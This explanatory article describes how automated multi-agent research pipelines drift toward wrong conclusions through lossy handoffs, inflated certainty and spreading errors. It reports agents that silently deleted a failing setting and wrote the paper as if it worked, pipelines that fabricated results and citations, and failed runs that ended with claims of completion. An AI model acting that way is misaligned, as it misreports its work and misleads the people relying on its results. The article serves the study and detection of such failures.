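# How Automated Research Pipelines of AI Agents Reach Wrong Conclusions, and How to Detect It

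## How AI agents divide up a research project

In an automated research pipeline, AI agents choose a hypothesis, run experiments, analyse the results and write a report, with little or no human help. Research groups have built these pipelines since 2024, mostly for machine learning, where experiments run as code and are scored on benchmarks. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper. Volunteers reviewed 140 of the papers and flagged 39 for integrity problems, a category that includes fabricated results and invented citations.

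A pipeline can reach a wrong conclusion even when every program in it runs to the end. Each agent works largely from what another agent has written, and few look back at the experiment itself.

### Agents and roles

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, picks an action such as running code or searching the literature, reads the result and picks the next action. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, use essentially this definition. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, also requires an agent to have a private memory that persists from one turn to the next. A critic that keeps running notes therefore counts as an agent, while a critic called afresh each time with no memory is a component that some agent uses. By this test, three of the ten systems that Akhbari maps contain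 a single agent, including AI Scientist-v2, which takes an open machine-learning topic and produces a manuscript.

When several agents share a study, they usually take the roles of a small laboratory. A planner turns a question into a list of experiments, an experimenter writes and runs the code, an analyst decides what the results mean, a writer drafts the paper, and a reviewer criticises it. The names of the roles vary between systems. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) use a system called Agent Laboratory, whose agents have academic job titles. A "PhD" and a "Postdoc" plan the experiments, two "Engineers" prepare the data code, and a "Professor" writes the report with the PhD.

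An agent's role consists mostly of a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials science, the analyser's instructions are to filter out silent failures, random noise and data leakage (test data that slips into training). The writer agent's instructions are to list missing controls, and it starts drafting only once it has confirmed that the evidence is complete. These instructions are sensible, but the model may not always follow them.

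*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that coded 26 systems on each stage of the research cycle, found that most of them automate running and analyzing experiments, but few use the results to generate new hypotheses.

Some recent systems drop fixed roles. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel and let each decide when to propose, test or analyse, because human-prescribed workflows had made the agents perform worse in preliminary trials. Gusev and Bernal Neira came to the same view after building several generations of structured tools, but they kept one role, in which a fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

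### How work moves between agents

In a handoff, one agent passes work to another, usually as a written summary. The record is the full account of what happened: code, data, outputs and logs. Systems differ in how much of the record they include with the summary and in who can read the full record.

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent works from the previous agent's output. In MetaGPT, a software-writing system that Akhbari describes, a product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, a project manager turns the design into a task list, and an engineer writes the code. Its designers fixed the format of each document to keep information from being distorted as it passed between agents. In a chain of research agents, the writer similarly works from the analyst's report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026)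 reports experiments in which a fifth to a half of what one agent had learned did not reach the next.

Other systems use a coordinator. In *ReasFlow* (2026), which does applied mathematics, a central "MetaAgent" settles the topic with the user, draws up a plan and calls separate agents for the literature survey, the algorithm, the proofs, the experiments and the writing. A coordinator has the widest view of the project, but often sees it only through other agents' reports. Glia, another of Akhbari's cases, is an extreme example. Its Supervisor can neither open the code nor run the simulator, and works only from the text of the task description and the Researcher agent's output. The designers restricted it this way because they wanted an independent reviewer rather than a second worker.

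The third arrangement is shared memory, a store of findings, scores and failed attempts that several agents read and write. An early example is AgentRxiv, a preprint server for agents from March 2025. Each laboratory of agents uploads its finished papers, and other laboratories search the archive and read the closest matches before planning their own work. Schmidgall and Moor asked their agents to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Over 40 papers, one laboratory raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could not read earlier papers, accuracy stalled at just under 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel with a shared archive reached 79.8%, but the comparison with the single laboratory is weak because each figure is the best score of its run, and the three laboratories produced 120 papers between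 them rather than 40. The method behind the 78.2% also helped on three other benchmarks, so the gain was probably not all luck.

A laboratory that uses AgentRxiv, however, retrieves only a paper, without the experiment behind it. Schmidgall and Moor checked by hand the code and output behind each accuracy they reported, but the agents had no such assurance about the papers they read. Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents a shared store of code as well as a forum for findings, so that one agent could download and run another's code.

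Real systems mix these arrangements. ReasFlow has a coordinator and a shared workspace, and FARS is a chain of stages that can all access a common store of files. Akhbari therefore separates who may send messages to whom from who decides which agent acts next, which a word like "hierarchical" doesn't distinguish.

### One hypothesis from idea to paper

FARS is a good system to follow step by step because its designers worked to keep claims linked to evidence. Suppose the hypothesis is that a small language model becomes more accurate if training starts with a slower warm-up, meaning that the size of the adjustments made at each step increases more gradually.

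A Lead Agent looks for gaps in the literature, and a Summarization Agent condenses each paper's methods, results and limitations. These summaries are the first unchecked text in the pipeline. For example, a summary might omit that an earlier test of slow warm-up used a far larger model. The system also stores the original paper, so the Lead Agent could find the missing detail there, but it would need a reason to look. It also has to trust the published results, since no agent reruns the experiments at this stage. Two more agents then criticize the idea and grade the proposal. A proposal normally has to pass the grading, but after repeated failures a "circuit breaker" picks the best draft and sends it on.

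The planning agent turns the proposal into ordered steps: set up the software, run the baselines, run the main experiment, decide whether the evidence justifies going on, and only then analyse further. Automatic checks can confirm that the plan has the right fields in the right order, but not that the proposal describes earlier work correctly. The choice of baseline depends on that description.

A control program now hands the steps to an experiment agent one at a time, and a separate review agent compares what the experiment agent plans to do with the proposal before any code runs. Tang and colleagues split the work this way because an agent that both carries out a study and reports on it may add experiments, change the criteria for success or claim success on incomplete results, and such deviations are hard to detect afterwards. The split does not remove the problem. Between steps the control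 program passes on summaries of earlier results, so the agent that tests slow warm-up may have the baseline's score only from a summary. When a step ends, the agent assesses its own work and the control program checks that the outputs are complete, but complete outputs can still be wrong. If the baseline ran with the wrong settings, the mistake affects every later comparison.

In the last stage, an Analysis Agent decides what the paper may claim and links each claim to experiments and files. A Writing Agent drafts the paper from these linked claims, and the system compares the numbers in the draft with the saved outputs. This comparison catches miscopied numbers, but an agent or a person still has to read the code or run it again to find out whether the saved outputs came from the planned experiment.

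Many pipelines check less than FARS does. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case from forecasting rather than research. The later stages of a pipeline never checked whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence, and the pipeline still gave a confident probability.

### Drift, crashes and coding faults

Drift is a growing gap between what a pipeline concludes and what its evidence supports, or between the question someone asked and the question the pipeline pursues. Unlike drift, a crash stops the program and is recorded in the log. For example, Agent Laboratory's coding module often wrote Python's exit command into its own code, which shut down the entire pipeline. Nobody could mistake the shutdown for a result, and Schmidgall and Moor added a filter to remove the command.

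A coding fault is a mistake in the program, such as a wrong variable or a skipped step. It can start a drift, but drift can also arise when all the code is correct. For instance, an analyst may describe a difference much smaller than the noise as an improvement, and the writer may then put that claim in the abstract.

Schmidgall and Moor describe a case in which planning agents sometimes proposed methods that depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. OpenAI's interface did not allow this setting for some of the models in use, so the code failed, and an agent fixed it by deleting the setting. The program then ran without errors but no longer tested the proposed method. Because the agents could not go back and change the plan, they wrote the paper as if the temperature setting had worked.

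Such quiet failures are also common outside research. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without a hard error. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark on which the best configurations completed 20 of 97 scientific workflows. Among the failed runs whose endings that study examined, three quarters ended with a message that the work was complete. The models tested were older than the best ones of late 2026, so the proportion may have changed.

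### MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the first taxonomy of multi-agent failures built from traces, the full logs of what agents did and wrote. They call it MAST. Six experts read 150 traces, each more than 15,000 lines long on average, and let the categories emerge from what they saw. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

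| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not noticing that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, withholding information |
| Task verification | 24% | stopping too early, checking too little, approving wrong output |

Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions between rounds. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems, and its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

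MAST covers programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, but not research, and its models are of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure if it misses its objective. This works when a program has to run or a problem has a known answer. A research pipeline has no known answer to check against, so a paper that reports a nonexistent gain would look like a success by most outward signs.

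Some of the catalogue probably still applies, especially the part on verification. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled, even when their prompts told them to be thorough. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on newer models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, whereas step repetition was common in both. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled 3,211 failed runs using a different taxonomy and traced them less to initial mistakes than to failures of repair, verification and agreement.

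### One agent or several

Evidence about automated research comes partly from groups of agents and partly from single agents that do every stage themselves. The number of agents in a system does not always show which kind it is. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a run involves four agents, but one chooses the question, does the study and writes it up. Another criticises that agent's candidate questions once, and a reviewer re-runs the finished study. Wen and colleagues' nine agents do form a group, but each goes through the whole research cycle in its own workspace.

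This difference affects how to interpret a failure. If an agent overstates the result of an experiment it ran itself, it already had the output, so better communication between agents would not have helped. A writer agent that received only a summary may repeat an overstatement because it has no way to notice it. Results from single agents are therefore good evidence about what can go wrong within a stage, but weak evidence about whether other agents would catch the error or spread it. Results from groups of agents working on coding or mathematics show how communication fails, but they are weak evidence about errors within a research stage, because someone can look up the answers to those tasks.

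The distinction between a single agent and a team is not perfectly sharp, because a single agent on a long project also runs out of room for its own history. ml-intern, a one-agent system in Akhbari's survey, automatically condenses its message log when it grows too long, and then depends on a summary of its own work. Akhbari also notes that studies rarely vary only the number of agents, so a difference in results between a team and a single agent may come from the memory, the starting instructions or the scoring.

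### A running example

Suppose a pipeline tests 20 changes to a training recipe, the choices of data, settings and schedule used to train a model. One change truly adds 1 point to the model's benchmark score, and the other 19 add nothing.

The agents can't measure these true effects directly. They measure each change's gain, which is the true effect plus noise, because two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting points get slightly different scores. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, so it is typically about as large as the one real effect. The pipeline keeps a change if its measured gain exceeds 1.64 points. This is a one-sided 5% test, so a change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing.

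An experimenter agent measures the gains, an analyst applies the threshold, and a writer reports what the analyst passes on. All the code is correct and no run crashes.

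## What is lost when one agent summarises its work for the next

In the running example, the analyst sees 20 measured gains, while the writer sees only the analyst's report. If the report is missing something important, the analyst may have noticed it and left it out, or never noticed it at all. On a real project nobody can tell which, because nobody has a list of what the analyst should have known.

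Yibo Liu made such lists for *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. That paper is the source of the earlier figure that a fifth to a half of what one agent had learned did not reach the next. The figure comes from 56 small text games, and Liu knew all their hidden rules in advance.

### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Liu calls each game a world and each attempt at it a life. During a life, the agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops the game. The agent does not know the goal at the start. Each game has five marks, the fifth of which is the goal, and the agent's score is the highest mark it reaches.

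One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the agent has made one further move first. An agent that takes more than three moves to do this loses the game. The agent isn't told these rules. It sees lamps change and games end, and has to work out which of its actions caused this.

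Each world comes in 16 versions, which share their rules but differ in layout and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so the next agent benefits from learning the rules but not from a memorised route. Every world has a designer's note that gives all its rules in at most 300 characters. A reference model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note, compared with 0.6% without it. A short note can therefore convey the rules in a form that an agent can use.

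Liu compared six conditions:

- **Solo:** an agent plays one life and receives nothing from the past.
- **Oracle:** an agent plays one life with the designer's note.
- **Relay:** eight agents play one life each. Each agent receives a 300-character note from the previous one, and writes a new note from that note and its own life.
- **Compaction relay:** this works like Relay, except that the agent writing a note can also read the record of all earlier lives. The next agent still receives only 300 characters.
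- **Record relay:** eight agents play one life each, and each receives the complete record of earlier lives instead of a note.
- **Memory:** one agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.

The record here contains every screen and action, but not the agents' reasoning. For the last four conditions, Liu averaged the scores of lives 5 to 8, when the agents had already had a chance to learn.

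### How much a chain of agents loses

All six models scored lower in Relay than in Memory:

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost | Memory life that matches the eighth Relay life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
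| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost is the gap between the Memory and Relay scores, divided by Memory's gain over Solo. With its whole history, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 4.41 − 1.96 = 2.45 marks. The chain gained 0.64 marks less, a loss of 26%. After eight lives, the chain scored about the same as a single agent did after four. For two of the weaker models, the chain's final score matched what a single agent reached in three lives or fewer. The chains learned slowly, but Relay scores kept rising until the last life.

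The loss depends on how hard a world is for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that its Memory agent solved within two lives, because an agent that has already worked out the rules only has to write them down. It lost 1.01 marks on the 23 worlds that the Memory agent solved after the fourth life or not at all. The weaker models lost relatively little on the worlds that were hardest for them, since they had learned little there to pass on. A stronger model therefore still loses marks, but on harder worlds. If research works the same way, a pipeline will lose most on questions that take several experiments to answer.

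### Where the loss arises

A Relay agent differs from a Memory agent in three ways. It is a new agent, it receives 300 characters instead of the whole history, and whoever wrote those characters had seen only an earlier note and one life. Liu's conditions change these one at a time. If R, C, F and M are the scores in Relay, Compaction relay, Record relay and Memory, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

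M − F is the loss from changing the agent, F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R is the additional loss from compressing it repeatedly, with each note based on the last.

For three models, Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where that model had lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24, which gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, since a new agent that read the full record did as well as one that had done the work itself. Repeated compression accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, so writing each note from the record recovered 70% of the loss. This recovery was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost slightly more marks from a single compression than from the repetition. The remedy therefore depends on a model that can summarise a long record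 well.

The 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high, because Liu picked the worlds with the largest measured loss, and some of them may have had unlucky Relay runs that almost any other condition would have beaten. The result for all 56 worlds avoids this problem. Across those worlds, Compaction relay raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

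Many systems write each summary from the last one, as Relay does, including single agents that repeatedly condense their own message logs, like ml-intern in the previous section. But Liu's worlds are small and synthetic, and Liu makes no claim about how large the loss would be in real projects such as programming.

### What the notes leave out

Liu also had a model grade the notes against a list of 323 facts about the worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol's Relay notes contained 30% of a world's facts after the first life and 50% after the fifth, then stopped improving. Its late notes got only 6% of the facts wrong but omitted about seven times as many. A fact that was right in one note was also right in the next 89% of the time, but when a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time.

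The notes were worse on hard worlds. In GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes for its ten worst worlds, 18% of the claims were false and only 16% were true general rules. The rest described what had happened in a single game. The next note repeated a false statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, likewise found that false statements were rare but could matter. Chu looked for summaries that gave an agent permissions or restrictions with no basis in the record. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries from two models, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The effect was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, where unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11, and Chu had not planned the analysis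 in advance.

### Why instructions did not help and longer notes did

Liu tried to get better notes from GPT-6.1 Sol by changing the request, again on its ten worst worlds:

| Request to the writer | Length limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note | 300 characters | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 characters | 1.57 | 1.65 |
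| Keep the same ledger | 600 characters | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what was verified and record unexplained observations | 1,500 characters | 3.49 | 3.83 |

None of these requests helped much, and some may have done harm. Longer notes did help. With the plain request, the score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, but rose no further at 3,000.

Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several lives to work out exists at first only as scattered observations. An agent that sees a lamp blink shortly before a game ends may not know that the blink matters, so it has nothing to enter in a ledger. A longer note has room to mention the blink anyway, and a later agent may connect it with something else. An agent with the whole record can read all the observations together. The 300-character limit was not the main obstacle, since a note of that length written from the full record did about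 as well as an ordinary note five times as long.

The same problem can occur in the running example. Suppose the pipeline tests its 20 changes in four separate rounds, and the one change that works has a measured gain of 0.9 points each time. This is below the threshold of 1.64, so the change is recorded as a failure in each round's summary. But averaging the four measurements halves the noise to 0.5 points, which lowers the threshold to 0.82, and the average gain of 0.9 passes. An agent could find the effect from the four measurements, but not from four reports of failure, however carefully each was written.

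### How a signal fades in a relay

In Liu's chains, every agent gains some experience of its own. In a simpler chain, agents only pass on a message, such as the verdict that a change to the training recipe works. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives how such a message decays.

Let the strength of the signal, μ, be the probability that the verdict is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A verdict that is always right has a strength of 1, and a coin flip has a strength of 0. Suppose that each handoff reverses the verdict with probability ε. A right verdict then stays right with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong one becomes right with probability ε, so the strength after one handoff is

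(1 − ε)μ − εμ = (1 − 2ε)μ

Each handoff multiplies the strength μ of a verdict by γ = 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that the handoff reverses the verdict. After L independent handoffs, the strength is γ^L times its starting value. If 5% of handoffs reverse the verdict, γ = 0.9 and five handoffs leave 0.9⁵ = 59% of the original strength. A verdict that was right 90% of the time at the start (μ = 0.8) would then be right about 74% of the time.

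The formula stops applying when a step adds new evidence. An agent that reruns the experiment or checks the data can strengthen the signal, which is why scores in Yibo Liu's Relay condition rose from life to life even though each handoff lost something. A research pipeline usually contains both steps that add evidence and steps that only summarise it. The formula describes the handoffs from analyst to writer to abstract better than it describes a series of experiments.

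It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent and equally likely in both directions. Both assumptions often fail when language models rewrite text.

### The telephone game

In several experiments, models retold a text in a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth between languages. Distortion built up along the chain, though restrictive prompts and controlling the models' temperature reduced it.

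*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested how much such results depend on the prompt. An earlier study had passed messages along a chain of 15 agents, telling each to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the replication removed this instruction, the messages moved away from their original meaning significantly faster. They did not differ significantly (p = 0.079) from messages in a third group of chains, where the prompt asked for inaccuracy, but a p-value this close to the usual cutoff is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike.

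An instruction to be accurate helps in the telephone game, but Yibo Liu's instructions barely helped in the hidden-rule worlds. This is probably because an agent in the telephone game has the whole message in front of it and only needs to copy it faithfully, while an agent in a hidden-rule world has to find the rule before it can pass it on.

Readers may not notice when AI retelling distorts the facts in a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that had passed through 100 rounds of AI retelling. They found the retold texts more polished and more credible, although the facts in them had deteriorated.

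### How doubt disappears from a summary

A summary can also keep a result but omit the uncertainty about it. An experimenter agent might report that a single run showed a gain of 1.9 points, with noise of about 1 point. If an analyst agent shortens this to "the change improves accuracy by 1.9 points", the number is still correct, but the writer agent has no reason to treat it with caution.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they paraphrase it. They had five models rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and a judge model compared how certain the two versions sounded. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings had changed in certainty. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For whole abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common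 as decreases, though the team has not yet checked its document-level measure against human judgements. Even for single sentences, people agree only weakly about which version sounds more certain, but the judge matched the consensus better than the average person did.

The team also had models rewrite their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With radiology reports, the changes kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 67%. Later rewrites did less damage than the relay formula would suggest, but the damage mostly made the text more confident.

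Adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of distorted paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removed the overall bias, but any single summary could still be unreliable.

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, tested a chain of three agents. The first interviewed a paper's author, the second turned the interview into structured notes, and the third answered readers' questions from those notes. Information was lost at both handoffs. A statement such as "we achieved 94.3% accuracy" could turn into a remark that accuracy was high. When they extracted notes from the same interview ten times, one of the author's stated limitations appeared in only seven versions. The notes had no adequate place for uncertainty, so they did not separate stated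 facts from reasonable inferences and uncertain claims, and the last agent presented all of them with equal confidence. The test covered only five papers, and its percentages are rough.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that handoffs in general have this weakness. An agent passes on the same decision whether it barely prefers an option or is sure of it, and the next agent cannot tell which. In the paper's tests, every model was less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty. A single confidence score may still be too little because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, it leaves out the alternatives that a later agent would need to revise the decision.

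Labelling uncertainty separately is an easy way to preserve more of it in a summary. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets or in a separate field marked "certainty", and had models compress each one to a few words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with the field and 14% with the brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed version longer did not help.

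Kwon's labels helped but Liu's ledger did not, probably for the same reason as in the telephone game. Kwon's notes already contained the doubt, and the label kept it from being cut, whereas Liu's agents had to fill in the ledger themselves before they understood the world.

### Writing each summary from the record

Liu advises storing the full record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. This takes more storage, but the agent that receives the summary doesn't have to read any more than before. If a system can't keep the record, Liu recommends longer summaries rather than more elaborate instructions.

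Liu, Kong and Pei prove that an ideal reader of all the original messages does at least as well as a reader who sees only something derived from them. Real models are not ideal readers, and they may make more mistakes as their input grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) therefore separates the harm done by working from a summary from the harm done by reading a long workspace. The second harm was evidently small in Liu's worlds, but a life there lasted at most 60 moves. The code, logs and outputs of a real study can be far too long for one agent to read, so the agent has to search them, and it may not know what to search for.

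Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a compromise in which agents can save their work to files and send the coordinator a short reference, instead of passing everything through the coordinator's summary. The company recommends this to limit the "game of telephone", but doesn't report how much it helps. The reference is useful only if the next agent opens the file, and agents sometimes repeat an approach that is already recorded as having failed.

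The closest evidence from real tasks comes from programming. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task and gave their successors the same files with different kinds of handoff. A poor handoff can make the successor repeat tests, reread files or undo correct work. Better handoffs reduced this extra work but had a smaller effect on how many tasks the agents solved. A pipeline can therefore finish its task and still lose much of what its earlier agents learned. Both agents in this experiment had the full task description from the start, whereas agents in a research pipeline have to pass on things that nobody knew when the study began.

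## How one agent's error becomes the group's conclusion

Besides losing information, handoffs can pass on mistakes unchanged. Suppose that, in the running example, a change with no real effect shows a gain of 1.9 points by chance. This exceeds the threshold of 1.64, so the analyst reports an improvement and the writer puts it in the paper. A planner reads the paper, adds the change to its standard recipe and designs the next experiments around it. Those experiments assume that the change works, and no agent has a reason to test it again.

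Suppose also that three other agents mention the gain in their own reports without running anything. The shared memory now holds four statements that the change adds 1.9 points. A reader who takes them for four separate measurements would calculate an average of 1.9 with noise of 0.5 points. A change with no effect would produce an average that high less than once in 10,000 times, but it would produce a gain that high in a single run about 3 times in 100. The three agents could have exposed the mistake by rerunning the experiment. If their runs had shown gains near zero, the average of all four runs would have been about 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.82 for four measurements.

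In what economists call an informational cascade, people treat earlier choices as evidence, so a belief spreads even though nobody has added any information. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing can happen in groups of agents. Memory makes it worse, because an agent can store an early error as an assumption and later retrieve it as if it were confirmation.

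In drug research, the initial error can be as small as a wrong identifier. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes agents for biological research whose software checks each drug's identifier before later steps use it. Without this check, a third of 30 test cases would have continued with the wrong molecule or an uncertain three-dimensional structure. Every later calculation could then run correctly and still describe the wrong molecule. The software used name searches in ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules, to repair all 13 chemistry errors it caught. The check also keeps wrong molecules out of the system's memory, where agents would find them during future tasks.

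### A model of how errors spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads through a group of agents over several rounds, in the way epidemiologists model an infection. An agent counts as adopting the claim if its output states or depends on it. The planner in the example above has therefore adopted the 1.9-point gain even if it never mentions the number.

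The probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t is s_i(t). Coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. The group has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

Two rates drive the model. The spread rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one output that contains it. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim again, whether through correction, outside checking or simple forgetting. The update from one round to the next is

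s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) f_i(t)

where f_i(t) is the probability that at least one source persuades agent i:

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term of the update covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. In this model, each source has an independent chance of passing on the claim, so an agent that sees it in four outputs is much more likely to adopt it than an agent that sees it in one.

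When the claim is still rare, the update becomes simpler. Nearly every agent is still free of the claim, so 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, and f_i(t) is close to β times the sum of the sources' probabilities. Coverage then multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ in each round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. If every agent reads k others, ρ = k. The claim grows at first if the multiplier is above 1, which means

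βρ > δ

Take five agents that all read one another, so that ρ = 4. For this arrangement, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Then βρ = 1.48, about 60 times δ, and the multiplier is 0.975 + 1.48 = 2.455. If one agent of the five starts with the claim, the full update equation gives the following coverage:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 49% | 78% | 92% | 96% | 97% |

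The multiplier is exact for the first round, but in the second it would put the share of agents holding the claim at an impossible 121%, because by then several agents are trying to persuade others that already hold it. No recovery rate could meet the condition for decline in this group, since δ would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability can't exceed 1. With recovery fixed at 0.025, the spread rate would have to fall below 0.025 / 4, or about 0.006.

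### What the fitted rates measure

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four arrangements of five agents. They ran each arrangement 20 times for five rounds:

| Arrangement | ρ | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered: a one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layered, with some two-way links | 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
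| Decentralised: everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

(The values of ρ follow from the arrangements. The range in the third row assumes that at least one link runs both ways.)

The low spread rate in the decentralised group doesn't mean that its agents are more sceptical. Each agent there has four sources, so the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%, close to the 92% for a single source in the chain.

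The claim in these runs was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact string. This makes infection easy to measure, but the runs provide little evidence about recovery. A codeword can't be wrong, so agents have no grounds to correct it, and a recovery rate near zero is to be expected. The fits therefore describe how text spreads through a group of agents better than how a false belief survives scrutiny. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of runs with meaningful false claims. The recovery rates were again 0.02 or less, but the model matched those logs less closely, and the claims had been worded to persuade.

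### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

In a strictly one-way chain, no claim can return to an agent that has already passed it on, so ρ = 0 whatever the spread rate. The condition βρ > δ then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. The condition therefore predicts that an error in the first agent will not grow.

The full equation gives a different answer. With the chain's fitted rates and the claim starting only in the first agent, coverage rises from 20% to 93% in four rounds. By then, the probability that the claim has reached the fifth agent is 0.92⁴ = 72%. The condition is right only about the very long run. Since nothing reinfects the first agent, it slowly loses the claim, and eventually the others do too. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the claim takes about 140 rounds to halve, and a research pipeline publishes its paper well before then.

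Xie and colleagues fitted the chain with the full equation, so the condition's failure doesn't affect their fit. But they started every agent in the model at the average coverage observed after the first round. In the model, the claim is therefore present along the whole chain from the start, so the good fit doesn't show that the model can predict how an error spreads from the first agent to the last.

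The condition also ranks the two layered arrangements in the wrong order. A single two-way link raises ρ from 0 to 1, so the condition predicts growth instead of decline. But the reported coverage was higher in the strict chain (92.0%) than in the chain with some two-way links (82.3%). Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

The condition is more useful for groups that discuss a question over many rounds, or that read and write a shared memory, than for a pipeline that mostly moves forward. In a forward pipeline, it's simpler to multiply together each handoff's probability of passing the error on, as in the 72% calculation above.

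### How far a planted error spreads

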